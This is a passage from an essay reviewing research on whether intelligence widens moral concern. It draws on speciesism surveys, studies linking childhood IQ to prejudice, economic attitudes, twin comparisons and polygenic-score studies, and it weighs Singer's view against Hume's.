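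Singer would welcome the result for dogs and pigs, since people who thought harder treated similar animals more alike. The result for humans and animals fits Hume's view better, because most of these people already believed that humans matter more, and reasoning led them to apply that belief more firmly.

The experiments had no neutral group, so encouraging reason may have raised the preference for humans, or encouraging emotion may have lowered it. In the first experiment, the researchers also excluded 145 of the 805 people for failing a check on the instructions. If different sorts of people failed in the two groups, the groups were no longer fully comparable. A few sentences of encouragement also don't make anyone better at reasoning, and someone with a high IQ might reach a different conclusion after thinking hard about a chimpanzee than someone with an average IQ would.

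### Surveys in which the less educated cared more

The General Social Survey has sampled a nationally representative group of Americans in each round since 1972 and has occasionally included questions about animals. Park and Valentino (2019), in *Animals Are People Too*, analysed answers from 1993, 1994 and 2008. About 30 per cent of respondents agreed that animals should have the same moral rights as human beings. About 40 per cent agreed that scientists should be allowed to do research that hurts animals such as dogs and chimpanzees if it produces new information about human health.

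More educated people were less likely to support animal rights in all six of Park and Valentino's analyses, which adjusted for age, sex, race, income, religious activity, political ideology and work in animal farming. The largest analysis included 2,260 people. If it measured education in years of schooling, as is usual in this survey, four more years would correspond to a drop in support for animal rights from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent. More educated people were also less opposed to animal experiments. That difference was smaller, but it was statistically significant in four of five analyses.

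In a 2002 survey of over 4,000 Ohioans, the sociologists Kendall, Lobao and Sharp similarly found that people with less education showed more concern for animals. If education is a fair stand-in for intelligence, these results are the opposite of what Singer's escalator predicts.

These results are also a reason not to infer attitudes to animals from attitudes to human groups. The article *Are Speciesists Stupid?*, by the animal rights organisation PETA, asks whether people who think humans are superior are "just not all that bright", based on studies that link lower intelligence or weaker abstract reasoning to racism and homophobia. Concern for people and concern for animals do tend to go together. Park and Valentino found that Americans who favoured government help with medical bills, or citizenship for the children of undocumented immigrants, were more likely to support animal rights.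 But two things can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. More educated people could be more tolerant of immigrants and less willing to give rights to animals, even though tolerance of immigrants and support for animal rights usually go together.

Part of the education gap may come from the wording. More educated people may be more likely to take "the same moral rights" literally, as including free speech and fair trials, and so disagree even if they care about animal suffering. Even Singer does not argue that animals should have every human right, such as a right to education. However, the question about experiments was not about equal rights, and more educated people were less protective of animals there too.

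Another possible explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. If people with less schooling are more prone to it, they will agree more often that animals should have equal rights. But they should also agree more often that scientists may hurt dogs, and they agreed less often. So acquiescence can't explain the whole pattern, though it might explain why education made less difference to views on experiments. It could also affect the Speciesism Scale, where agreeing with any of five of the six claims raises a person's score. If less educated people agreed too readily, their scores were too high, and the true correlation between education and speciesism would be a little above -0.02, closer to the national surveys.

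Park and Valentino's adjustments for politics and religion may also have made education's effect on support for animal rights look more negative than it is. If going to college makes people more liberal or less religious, and this makes them more supportive of animal rights, then politics and religion are mediators, and adjusting for them removes a positive part of education's effect.

### The underdog hypothesis

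Another explanation for the reversal is the underdog hypothesis, that people with little power sympathise more readily with other powerless beings. Someone with low pay and a bullying manager, for example, may see something of their own position in a caged hen's. The same idea could explain why women tend to care more about animals than men do. Park and Valentino quote a feminist version, in which women's experience of being dominated makes them more concerned about animal rights.

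Park and Valentino's own results only partly support the hypothesis. Women were more likely than men to support animal rights and to oppose experiments in every analysis. But the hypothesis should also apply to poorer people and non-white Americans. Both groups leaned towards supporting animal rights, though mostly by margins that could be due to chance, and they were less opposed to experiments than richer and white respondents were. Agreeing with statements in favor of both animal rights and experiments looks more like acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states, than sympathy for the underdog. Park and Valentino suggest another reason for the income gap on experiments, which is that richer people may be more willing to pay extra for medical research that doesn't use animals.

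If the underdog hypothesis is even partly right, social class could hide a positive effect of intelligence on concern for animals. A new invented example uses the same 1,000 children from professional families, 60 per cent of whom are high scorers, and 1,000 from manual workers' families, 20 per cent of whom are. In this example, scoring high makes a child 5 percentage points more likely to support animal rights as an adult, whatever their background. Growing up in a professional family makes them 15 points less likely to, because they have never been the underdog.

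| Family | High scorers who support animal rights | Low scorers who support animal rights |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 180 of 600 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Manual | 90 of 200 (45%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| All | 270 of 800 (34%) | 420 of 1,200 (35%) |

Intelligence widens concern in both kinds of family, but high scorers in the whole sample are slightly less supportive because most of them come from professional families, where support is lower. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that intelligence made no difference or slightly narrowed concern.

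Class can exaggerate or hide an effect of intelligence on an attitude, depending on how class relates to each. If children from better-off families score higher on intelligence tests and are also more likely to hold the attitude, as with vegetarianism in the British cohort, class makes the effect of intelligence look bigger than it is. If they score higher but care less about animals, class makes a positive effect look smaller, and can even make it look negative. Better adjustment for class would therefore not always shrink the link between intelligence and moral concern, and it might reveal one in American attitudes to animals.

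The example shows only that a positive effect of intelligence could be hidden. The same survey results would appear if intelligence had no effect and education reduced concern for animals. Biology students, for instance, may come to accept animal experiments after seeing what researchers learn from them.

Newer national data don't show whether the education gap still exists. Faunalytics, an organisation that reports research for animal advocates, summarises an August 2024 survey of 2,074 US residents in *Public Support For Animal Protection In The United States*. Pet owners, people cutting down on meat and people with vegetarian friends were more concerned about animal suffering, while men and zoo visitors were less concerned. Faunalytics doesn't list education as a predictor, which could mean that it made no difference or that the researchers didn't test it.

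Some of the questions were unlikely to reveal a difference between groups because most respondents gave the same answer. About 90 per cent, for example, supported state laws giving pigs enough room to stand up and turn around. Respondents could also agree without treating animal suffering as a high priority. When they ranked it against issues such as healthcare and climate change, it came near the middle, at 5.4 on a ten-point scale.

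### Stand-ins for intelligence

None of these surveys and experiments measured intelligence. No published study appears to have reported how scores on an intelligence test correlate with scores on the Speciesism Scale, so education and thinking style have to serve as stand-ins for intelligence.

Education is an imperfect proxy for intelligence. People who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in education longer, but so do people who have rich parents or don't mind exams. Education can also change people's views by changing who they spend time with, and it may have influenced diet in this way.

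Open-minded thinking has less to do with intelligence, since a brilliant person can still be dogmatic. In the study of 242 Americans, dogmatism was the part of the open-mindedness questionnaire that correlated most strongly with speciesism, at 0.21. That result concerns how people hold their beliefs and is weak evidence about how well they could solve a puzzle.

The Cognitive Reflection Test comes closer to measuring intelligence, because people have to answer trick questions correctly, like the one about the runner in second place. Bègue and Vezirian (2023), in *Analytic cognitive style is inversely related to meat consumption*, used it in two studies with 7,283 participants in total and found that more analytic people ate less meat. But that result is about diet rather than speciesism, and the people Wilks and colleagues surveyed who had chosen to be vegetarian were less speciesist than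 the meat-eaters but no more reflective.

Cognitive reflection and open-mindedness are also not interchangeable. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* argues that the test reflects only how much people think, while open-mindedness also concerns the direction of their thinking. Someone can think about a question for a long time but only to defend their first answer. Newton and colleagues (2023) found that open-minded thinking predicted who held false beliefs about COVID-19 much better than the Cognitive Reflection Test did. If the same is true of beliefs about animals, a study showing that open-minded people are less speciesist could tell us little about people with high IQs.

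The General Social Survey could provide a more direct test. In many years it has included a ten-word vocabulary quiz, a rough measure of verbal ability. Where the same people answered the quiz and the questions about animals, researchers could compare their scores with their answers, first without adjustment and then among people with similar schooling and family backgrounds. If class has been hiding a positive effect of ability, that effect should appear in the second comparison.

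## Childhood intelligence and later prejudice against human groups

Unlike the research on speciesism, research on prejudice against people has scores from real intelligence tests, taken about twenty years before anyone asked about attitudes. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, Deary, Batty and Gale (2008) studied 7,070 members of the 1970 British cohort, in which childhood IQ was also linked to vegetarianism. They compared test scores at age ten with answers at thirty to questions about race, working women, authority and trust in politics. People who gave liberal answers on one subject tended to do so on the others, so the researchers treated the answers as signs of a single liberal outlook. Children with higher scores were more likely to have this outlook as adults, and part of the link ran through their educational qualifications.

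Hodson and Busseri (2012), in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, separated racism from the rest of that outlook. They reanalysed the published correlations for 15,874 people, made up of the same 7,070 people and 8,804 born in March 1958, who took tests at 11 and answered the attitude questions at 33. Because both papers use the same data from the 1970 cohort, they don't provide independent evidence about it.

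Five items measured racism, such as whether people would mind working with members of other races or having a family of a different race move in next door. Other items measured social conservatism, which here meant respect for authority and support for traditional sex roles. These included statements that schools should teach children to obey authority and that family life suffers if a mother works full-time.

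Acquiescence is unlikely to explain the results for racism. Agreeing is the tolerant answer to both racism items that Hodson and Busseri quote. If people with low test scores tend to agree with whatever they read, these items would make them look less racist than they are. But agreeing with the conservatism items raises a person's conservatism score, so acquiescence could exaggerate the link between low test scores and conservatism.

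### The size of the link

| Group | Correlation of childhood g with adult racism | Effect after adjusting for class and education | Effect after also adjusting for conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men born in 1958 | -0.19 | -0.11 | -0.01 |
| Women born in 1958 | -0.17 | -0.07 | 0.02 |
| Men born in 1970 | -0.24 | -0.17 | -0.01 |
| Women born in 1970 | -0.29 | -0.25 | -0.15 |

The last two columns give the expected change in racism, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of g. Before any adjustment, g and racism share between 3 and 8 per cent of their variance. If racism scores follow a bell curve, a man born in 1970 who scored 15 points above average at ten would be expected to fall at about the 41st percentile for racism at thirty. This link is stronger than the one with vegetarianism, but people with high and low g still overlap a lot in racism.

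Hodson and Busseri make the link sound larger by writing that 62 per cent of the boys with below-median intelligence in the 1970 cohort, and 65 per cent of the girls, had above-median racism as adults. These figures come from a conversion called a binomial effect size display, which adds half the correlation to 50 per cent (50 plus 12 for the boys), not from counting people. If both measures follow bell curves, correlations of this size imply about 58 and 59 per cent. A person above the median also isn't necessarily racist, since in a tolerant population they might only agree with a tolerant statement instead of strongly agreeing.

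Adjusting for class and education shrinks the link between childhood intelligence and later prejudice in every group, by 14 per cent for the women born in 1970 and by more than half for the women born in 1958. As with vegetarianism, education could be a mediator or a proxy for differences between families. The adjustment also leaves out the parents' views on other races. A child whose parents disliked foreigners and owned few books might do worse on a vocabulary test and grow up to dislike foreigners, even if lower intelligence did not cause the dislike.

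### Why the mediation model can't settle the direction of cause

Hodson and Busseri propose that people with lower ability find a complicated world harder to deal with, so they are drawn to conservative views that offer order and stability, and those views encourage prejudice. To test this, they fitted a mediation model, which splits the link between ability and prejudice into a part that passes through conservative views and a part that doesn't.

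For women born in 1970, each extra standard deviation of g was associated with 0.33 standard deviations less conservatism, and each extra standard deviation of conservatism with 0.31 standard deviations more racism. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of g on racism of about -0.10. The direct effect was -0.15, for a total of -0.25, so about 41 per cent of the effect passed through conservatism. In the other three groups, that share was 92 per cent or more.

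These percentages assume that conservatism comes before racism. The researchers measured both in the same year of each person's life, so the timing can't confirm it. At least three different accounts are possible:

```
Ideology first:   child's IQ  --->  conservatism  --->  racism
Racism first:     child's IQ  --->  racism  --->  conservatism
Upbringing:       child's IQ  <---  upbringing  --->  conservatism  --->  racism
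```

Suppose IQ correlates with conservatism at -0.4, conservatism correlates with racism at 0.4, and IQ correlates with racism at -0.16. (These numbers are invented, but they are close to those for the men born in 1970.) If the model places conservatism before racism, the indirect effect is -0.4 × 0.4 = -0.16, and conservatism accounts for the whole link between IQ and racism. If the model places racism first, IQ has an indirect effect on conservatism of about -0.06, through racism, and a direct effect of about -0.34, which add up to -0.4. Both models reproduce all three correlations exactly, so no test of fit can show which is correct.

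The near-total mediation slightly favours putting ideology first, because if racism came first, the direct effect would vanish only by coincidence. But the upbringing account, in which intelligence affects neither attitude, predicts the same pattern. The conservatism and racism measures may also overlap too much for one to explain the other. They correlated at 0.65 among men born in 1958. If both reflect one general outlook, as Deary and colleagues assumed, adjusting racism for conservatism partly adjusts it for itself.

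Testing people as children at least means that their adult attitudes can't have affected their scores. Hodson and Busseri also analysed an American sample without this advantage, in which 254 undergraduates took a test of abstract reasoning and answered questions about homosexuality in the same study. Students who reasoned better were less prejudiced (-0.36), and knowing more gay people seemed to explain 11 per cent of the link. But gay students may be less likely to come out to someone who is hostile to them, so prejudice could instead reduce the number of gay people a student knows about.

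Even if the ideology-first account is right, its mechanism differs from Singer's escalator. On Hodson and Busseri's account, people with high scores are less prejudiced because they have less need for order, and they may never have thought about strangers' interests.

### The pooled evidence

*The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) reports two meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Across 67 samples with 84,017 people, cognitive ability correlated at -0.20 with right-wing attitudes. The link was strongest for authoritarianism (-0.30), which combines obedience to authority with hostility to people who break social norms, and weaker for conservatism (-0.13). Across 23 samples with 27,011 people, cognitive ability correlated at -0.19 with prejudice. The correlation was -0.28 for ethnocentrism,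 a dislike of other ethnic groups in general, and -0.16 for prejudice against particular groups.

The British cohorts provided 15,874 of the 27,011 people in the prejudice analysis, so the analysis is less of an independent check than it looks. It also probably understated the link in these cohorts. When a study had used several kinds of test, Onraet and colleagues kept the kind that was rarest in the other samples. For the 1970 cohort, this was a test of repeating strings of digits, which correlated with racism at about -0.12, roughly half the figure for g.

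They found little sign that researchers had left contrary results unpublished, and correcting for that possibility changed the average for prejudice only from -0.19 to -0.17. It is fairly safe to conclude that, in the mostly Western samples psychologists have used, people with lower test scores express more prejudice of the kinds psychologists usually ask about.

Right-wing attitudes also correlated more strongly with tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary (-0.23), than with tests of solving unfamiliar problems (-0.13). The pattern for prejudice was similar (-0.26 and -0.15), but the difference between those two figures fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance. If people became more tolerant by reasoning about what they owe to others, we might expect problem-solving to matter at least as much as vocabulary. People build up their vocabulary by reading and talking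 to educated people, which also teaches them what educated people approve of.

### Less prejudice, or different prejudices?

Most of these studies asked about ethnic minorities, immigrants or gay people. Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, covered a wider range of groups. Their data came from the 2012 American National Election Study, in which 5,914 people rated how warmly they felt towards various groups and took the ten-word vocabulary quiz from the General Social Survey.

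People with low scores were colder towards groups that Americans see as liberal or unconventional, and towards groups whose members have little choice about belonging, such as ethnic minorities. People with high scores were colder towards groups seen as conservative, conventional and freely chosen. The press release published by PsyPost (2016) gives Christians, the military and big business as examples. Overall, Brandt and Crawford found about as much bias among high scorers as low scorers. Brandt cautioned in Medical Xpress (2016) that the measure of ability was "essentially a vocabulary test".

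The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *Intelligence and Prejudice*, concluded that intelligent people are just as prejudiced as others, only towards different groups. But whether overall prejudice is equal depends on which groups the survey includes. If it had included five more ethnic minorities and left out big business and the military, low scorers would have appeared more prejudiced. The survey does still show that high scorers aren't warmer towards every group.

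In *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity*, Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024) confirmed this with 9,035 people from the 2012 survey and its 2016 successor. The 2012 half largely repeats Brandt and Crawford's sample. Respondents rated 24 groups in 2012 and 21 in 2016 on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After adjustment for age, sex, race, income and education, someone who got all ten words right differed in average warmth from someone who got none right by less than one point in either year.

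People with higher ability tended to have a bigger gap between their feelings towards political allies and opponents. The table shows how many degrees colder the model predicts people will feel towards a group at the far end of the other side than towards one at the far end of their own. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average vocabulary score.

| | Low scorers | High scorers |
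|---|---|---|
| Liberals, 2012 | 12 | 38 |
| Liberals, 2016 | 30 | 51 |
| Conservatives, 2012 | 34 | 44 |
| Conservatives, 2016 | 34 | 33 |

Among liberals, the gap was more than 20 degrees wider for high scorers in both years. Among conservatives, it was 10 degrees wider in 2012 and no wider in 2016. Cassario and colleagues suggest that high scorers know more about politics and can more easily tell which groups are on their side. A liberal who has barely heard of Christian fundamentalists has little reason to feel cold towards them. On this explanation, intelligence helps people apply loyalties they already have, as Hume's view predicts.

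In a third study, with 3,498 people, the researchers found no link between political animosity and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. However, each person answered at most three of the test's trick questions, and the researchers estimated many of the missing answers statistically, so they could have missed a small effect.

These surveys are evidence against the idea that intelligence makes people friendlier to everyone, but they are less informative about moral concern. Someone can feel cold towards fundamentalists and still think their pain matters as much as anyone's and that they should have the same rights. Feeling cold towards big business doesn't mean denying moral weight to any particular being.

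The groups that high and low scorers dislike also differ in power. An ethnic minority is usually more vulnerable than the military, so high scorers might be warmer towards the weak and colder towards the strong, which would count as wider moral concern. But party loyalty would produce the same ratings, because American liberals tend to side with minorities and conservatives with the military. A better test would use groups that are weak but not liberal, such as poor, devout people in rural areas. If high scorers were warmer than low scorers towards them too, sympathy for the weak would be the more likely explanation. Animals are weak and belong to neither political side, and more educated Americans were less inclined to give them rights.

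The racial attitudes of earlier generations suggest an explanation based on social norms. Wodtke (2016) studied verbal ability and racial attitudes among white Americans. According to The Journalist's Resource, high-scoring white people born earlier in the twentieth century expressed views close to "old-fashioned racism", as low scorers did. High scorers in general were more likely to reject prejudice and endorse racial equality, but they didn't necessarily support policies to remedy racial inequality. If reasoning well were enough to make people see that race is morally irrelevant, the older high scorers should have seen it too. Singer could reply that public argument had not yet reached that conclusion when they were young, but he would then have to give up the prediction that the better reasoners of any generation will have wider moral circles.

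### Economic views

Lewis and Bates (2018) used the same two British birth cohorts and found that children with higher scores grew up to have more conservative economic views, which means opposing redistribution and government intervention in markets. We might expect the opposite if high scorers were more concerned about the weak in general, because redistribution gives money to the poor. Jedinger and Burger (2021), in *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, put the correlations at 0.19 for the 1970 cohort and 0.25 for the 1958 cohort. In the 1958 cohort, childhood intelligence was more closely linked to economic conservatism than to lower racism.

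Vegetarians in the 1970 cohort supported redistribution more than other people did. Higher childhood IQs in that cohort generally went with opposing redistribution, so the vegetarians' higher IQs are unlikely to explain their support for it. Something else, perhaps a concern for fairness or the influence of their friends, must have made them more supportive.

The link with economic views is much weaker elsewhere. Across 20 samples with 46,426 people, Jedinger and Burger found an average correlation of 0.07 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). In the American samples it was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that 95 per cent of similar future studies would find correlations between -0.16 and 0.29, so the average is a poor guide to any one country. The correlation was 0.11 when researchers asked about particular policies, but about zero when they asked people to label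 themselves as economically liberal or conservative.

People can oppose redistribution and still care about the poor as much as its supporters do. Suppose two people care equally about a family on a low income. One thinks higher benefits will help the family, and the other thinks the taxes needed to pay for them will put the parents out of work. They disagree about facts, much as people can disagree about whether pigs suffer. Jedinger and Burger discuss one theory of this kind, that intelligent people "think more like economists" and so see benefits in free markets that others miss.

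Another theory is self-interest, since intelligent people tend to earn more and redistribution would cost them money. Lewis and Bates found that education and social class in adulthood accounted for part of the British link. In a Swedish study that Jedinger and Burger describe, men with higher test scores wanted less redistribution, partly because they earned more and partly because they believed that success comes from effort and not luck, which is a factual claim but also a convenient belief for rich men.

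Jedinger and Burger tested the theories on 3,375 Americans from the 2016 election survey. Higher ability was associated with higher income, and through it with more conservative economic views, but also with less need for certainty, and through that with more left-wing economic views. The two tendencies could largely cancel out, which would explain why the American correlation is near zero. This was another mediation model fitted to a survey taken at one time, so it can't show what caused what.

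To separate concern for the poor from beliefs about a programme's effects, researchers could ask people how much tax they would pay for a programme if they assumed it would help the poor without harming the economy. If high scorers were still less willing to pay than low scorers with the same income, that would suggest less concern. Researchers could also ask about subsidies that benefit the well-off. People who oppose redistribution because they trust free markets should also object to these subsidies, while well-off people protecting their own money should not.

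Until someone does this, the economic results don't show that intelligent people care less about the poor. But they weaken the case for treating low racism scores as a sign of wide moral concern. In Britain, people who score high on intelligence tests give more generous answers than others about having a neighbour of another race, which costs them nothing, but not about redistribution, which costs high earners money.

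### Whether the link continues among the gifted

Most people in these samples have IQs between 70 and 130, so the correlation mainly reflects that range, and the trend could level off above it. *Exploring exceptional minds* (Krolo, Sparfeldt and Rost, 2025) compared German adults who had been identified as gifted in childhood with adults who had not, and found that the two groups' political views were largely the same.

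The result is less surprising than it sounds. If the average correlation of -0.13 between ability and conservatism also holds at high levels of ability, people with an IQ of 130 should be, on average, only about a quarter of a standard deviation less conservative than people with an IQ of 100. A study would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, more than the German study had. Where high ability goes with liberal social views and conservative economic ones, the two will also tend to cancel out on a single left-right scale.

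So the study can't show that the trend stops, though it makes a steep rise in liberal views among the most intelligent unlikely. It also compared general political views, and two groups with the same politics could still feel differently about foreigners. The five questions on racism in the British cohorts may miss any further change, because someone with an IQ of 115 who gives the most tolerant answer to all five already has the lowest possible score, and someone with an IQ of 145 can't score lower.

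## Comparing siblings and using genes to isolate intelligence

The British studies adjusted for family background mainly by using the parents' jobs, which are a poor measure of home life. Comparing siblings avoids this problem because researchers don't need to measure the home. Two sisters who grew up together shared their parents' social class, politics and books, so these can't explain why one sister has a higher IQ or cares more about animals than the other.

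Suppose two sisters have IQs of 115 and 125, and both score 7 out of 10 for concern about animals. In another family, the sisters have IQs of 85 and 95, and both score 4. Across the four women, higher IQ goes with more concern. But within each family the brighter sister is no more concerned, so the whole link comes from differences between the families. If the brighter sister had scored a point higher in each family, family background couldn't have explained that point. With hundreds of families, researchers subtract the family's average from each sibling's IQ and attitude score, then check whether the remaining differences are correlated.

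Siblings still differ in ways that could affect both IQ and attitudes. Full siblings share, on average, only half of the genetic variants that differ between people, so one sister may inherit variants that make her both better at puzzles and more interested in unfamiliar ideas. She may also have had a better teacher. Siblings also influence each other, which can hide a real effect of intelligence. If a clever girl gives up meat and persuades her brother to do the same, comparing them would show no difference in diet, even if her intelligence led to her decision.

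### Identical twins in Sweden

Identical twins share their genes as well as their home. *Quantifying Bias from Measurable and Unmeasurable Confounders* (Ahlskog and Oskarsson, 2022) used data on Swedish twins born between 1943 and 1958, who had rated 34 policy proposals from very bad to very good. The IQ scores came from the army's conscription tests, so this part of the study covers only men (about 700).

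After adjusting only for age, men who scored 15 IQ points higher differed in their views on the average proposal by 0.12 standard deviations, regardless of direction. Adjusting also for the men's birthplace, education, income and occupation, and for their parents' education and income, reduced this difference by about a third. Comparing each man with his twin then reduced the remaining difference by only 16 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

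That average includes many proposals that were only weakly linked to IQ. For the eight proposals where the link was statistically significant before the twin comparison, only 52 per cent of it remained afterwards. We should expect some of this drop, because choosing the significant links favours those that chance had exaggerated.

The results closest to moral concern are less encouraging. In their supplement, Ahlskog and Oskarsson combined six proposals into one scale: harsher prison sentences, fewer refugees, less foreign aid, a language test for citizenship, less labour immigration and less support for immigrants' cultures. An extra 15 IQ points went with 0.33 standard deviations less support for these policies, or 0.19 after the usual adjustments. Between twins, there was almost no link, with the same IQ difference going with 0.02 standard deviations more support (95 per cent confidence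 interval from 0.13 less to 0.18 more). On its face, this means the twin with the higher IQ was no more generous to foreigners and criminals than his brother.

But twin comparisons can hide real effects, partly because of errors in the IQ test. Subtracting one twin's score from the other's removes most of the real variation in IQ but none of the luck on the day. Ahlskog and Oskarsson give a formula for simple comparisons with no other adjustments:

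share of the effect that survives = 1 − e / (1 − ρ)

Here e is the share of the variation in scores that comes from error, and ρ is the correlation between the siblings' scores. If e is 0.1, the estimate among unrelated people, for whom ρ is 0, is 90 per cent of the true effect. It falls to 80 per cent for ordinary siblings if their scores correlate at 0.5, and to 50 per cent for identical twins if theirs correlate at 0.8. The estimate from twins can therefore be much smaller than the one from unrelated people even if family background didn't inflate the latter.

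Twins who talk often may also come to share opinions. Among twins who had reported how often they were in contact, Ahlskog and Oskarsson found an average IQ effect of 0.09, but they estimated an effect of 0.15 for twins with no contact. For this reason, they advise particular caution about the IQ results.

### A lottery at conception

Researchers can use genetic data to study differences in intelligence that don't come from upbringing or luck on a test. A polygenic score predicts a trait from many DNA variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. To find the weights, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken intelligence tests. A person can have zero, one or two copies of each variant. If one variant adds 0.2 IQ points per copy and another subtracts 0.1, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.3 points from them. The score is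 the sum of these tiny amounts across the genome.

The score alone doesn't control for family background, because parents with high scores tend to pass on high scores and may also fill the house with books. But chance determines which of the parents' variants a child inherits. A mother with one copy of a variant has a 50 per cent chance of passing it on to each child, whatever her income or politics. On average, then, a child's score equals the mean of the parents' scores, and any difference from that mean is due to chance.

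Researchers can use this luck by comparing children whose parents have the same average score. Chance gives some of these children a higher score than their parents' average would predict and others a lower one, much as a coin toss decides who gets the drug in a medical trial. If those with higher scores grow up with different attitudes from the rest, social class can't be the reason. Adoption can help in a similar way, because if an agency places babies at random, their scores are unrelated to the homes they grow up in.

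To turn this into an estimate for intelligence, researchers divide one effect by another:

effect of IQ on attitude = effect of score on attitude / effect of score on IQ

Mendelian randomization uses genetic differences to estimate how much intelligence affects moral concern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a polygenic score one standard deviation higher raises IQ by 3 points (0.2 standard deviations) and concern for animals by 0.06 standard deviations. If the extra concern comes entirely from the higher IQ, then raising IQ by 15 points, or one standard deviation, would raise concern by 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3 standard deviations.

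The formula assumes that the genes affect attitudes only through intelligence. Suppose some of the variants also make people more open to new experiences, and this openness accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06. The extra 3 points of IQ then produced only 0.02, so the true effect of 15 points is 0.1, but the formula still gives 0.3. Scaling from 3 points to 15 multiplies the error by five, from 0.04 to 0.2. If the variants made people more open only by raising their intelligence, there would be no error, because openness would then be a mediator, one of the ways intelligence affects attitudes.

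Random inheritance can't correct mistakes in the weights given to genetic variants either. Suppose intelligent people often have children with liberal people. Their children will tend to inherit variants for both intelligence and liberal views, so researchers looking for the genetics of intelligence may give weight to a variant that affects only politics. Chance still decides which children inherit that variant, but it affects their views without affecting their intelligence.

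### Adopted and biological children in Minnesota

In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (2024), Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues used both methods to study over 300 Minnesota families. The children took full IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32. Of the 619 with complete data, 293 were their parents' biological children, 248 were adoptees born in South Korea, and 78 were adoptees of European ancestry.

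The researchers combined scales of authoritarianism, economic equality, social liberalism and government spending into one measure of left-wing views. The items included the statements that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn, and that marijuana should be legal. The table shows how many standard deviations further left the model predicts a person will be for each extra 15 points of IQ.

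| Method | Effect of IQ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measured IQ, across families | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Measured IQ, within families | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| Measured IQ, within families, adjusted for education and income | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.44 |
| Genetic estimate | 0.59 | 0.31 to 0.86 |
| Genetic estimate, adjusted for parents' scores | 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.91 |
| Genetic estimate, adjusted for parents' scores, education and income | 0.38 | -0.10 to 0.86 |

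About three quarters of the link with measured IQ remained in comparisons between siblings, so a shared home doesn't seem to explain most of it. But 131 of the 213 sibling pairs included at least one adoptee. Adoptive siblings aren't genetically related, so comparing them controls for their shared home but not for genes that might affect both intelligence and politics.

The genetic estimates help here because they rely either on adoption or on the random inheritance of genes at conception. The polygenic score had an effect of 0.15 on left-wing views. Dividing 0.15 by 0.54 shows that the score must have raised IQ by about 0.28 standard deviations, or 4 points, and so explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in IQ.

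A score this weak needs a large sample. Edwards and colleagues calculated their chance of getting a significant result if the true effect is 0.30 (their statistical power). It was 56 per cent for the basic genetic estimate, 40 per cent after adjusting for the parents' scores, and 27 per cent after also adjusting for education and income.

Low power makes significant results misleadingly large. In the model that adjusts for the parents' scores, the margin of error meant that an estimate had to be at least 0.37 to be significant. So if the true effect was 0.30, every significant estimate would have been too high by at least a fifth. Edwards and colleagues call this the winner's curse and warn that their significant genetic estimates are probably larger than the true effects. A genetic estimate of 0.54 is therefore poor evidence that intelligence matters more than the sibling comparison suggests.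 The statistical tests also couldn't rule out that the two methods were measuring the same effect.

Adjusting for education and income reduced the genetic estimate from 0.54 to 0.38, but the interval includes both no effect and a very large one, so the adjusted estimate is not much use. The estimate from measured IQ hardly changed, but it was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of attitudes they had tested. Edwards and colleagues suggest that intelligence may change how people think about politics directly, but given these figures, university could easily be responsible for part of the effect.

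The placement of the adoptees is a smaller worry. Among those of European ancestry, the polygenic scores were related to features of the adoptive families, which suggests that the agencies hadn't placed them entirely at random. The Korean adoptees showed no such relationship, and allowing for selective placement barely changed the results.

### What the Minnesota questions measured

The study is the strongest evidence so far that intelligence causes some social attitudes. It covered attitudes to things like obedience, marijuana and redistribution, and none of the questions was about animals. Someone can support legal marijuana because they want to smoke it, rather than out of concern for others. The clearest results were for authoritarianism. Within families, an extra 15 IQ points lowered authoritarianism scores by 0.35 standard deviations. People who reject obedience may be more willing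 to question how others treat the weak, but they may also just dislike taking orders.

The equality scale comes closer to concern for people who are worse off. IQ didn't significantly predict it within families, and neither did the genetic estimate after adjusting for the parents' scores. These tests had too little statistical power to rule out an effect of intelligence on egalitarian views, but the evidence is weakest on the political scale closest to moral concern.

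Higher IQ also went with less conservative economic views across families, whereas in the British cohorts it went with more conservative ones. Edwards and colleagues suggest that American politics may have changed in the 2010s, when educated voters moved left over social issues. Intelligent people who moved with them may then have picked up their new allies' views on economics. If so, their economic views came from political loyalty and had little to do with reasoning about the poor. The researchers also suggest that intelligence may help people "identify and support prestigious beliefs". The random inheritance of genes can't rule this out, because a gene that helps someone spot the admired opinion still affects their attitudes through intelligence.

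### Newer genetic studies from the Nordic countries

Studies of Swedish fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings, give some support to the Minnesota results. *It Matters What and Where We Measure* (Ahlskog 2023) compared about 3,000 of these twins using a polygenic score for education, which reflects intelligence but also other traits that keep people in school, such as persistence. The twin with a score one standard deviation higher was 0.14 standard deviations less socially conservative, but no different in economic views. A score for education had a somewhat larger effect in Minnesota, 0.19 on the combined measure of left-wing views, as we'd expect if the winner's curse had inflated the results of the Minnesota study, which was smaller.

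Petrova (2026), in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left*, describes a later study in which Ahlskog used a score for cognitive performance instead. Twins with higher scores were again less socially conservative, whether they had grown up rich or poor. The average effect on economic views was practically zero, because higher scores increased support for taxes and redistribution among twins from poorer families and reduced it among twins from affluent families.

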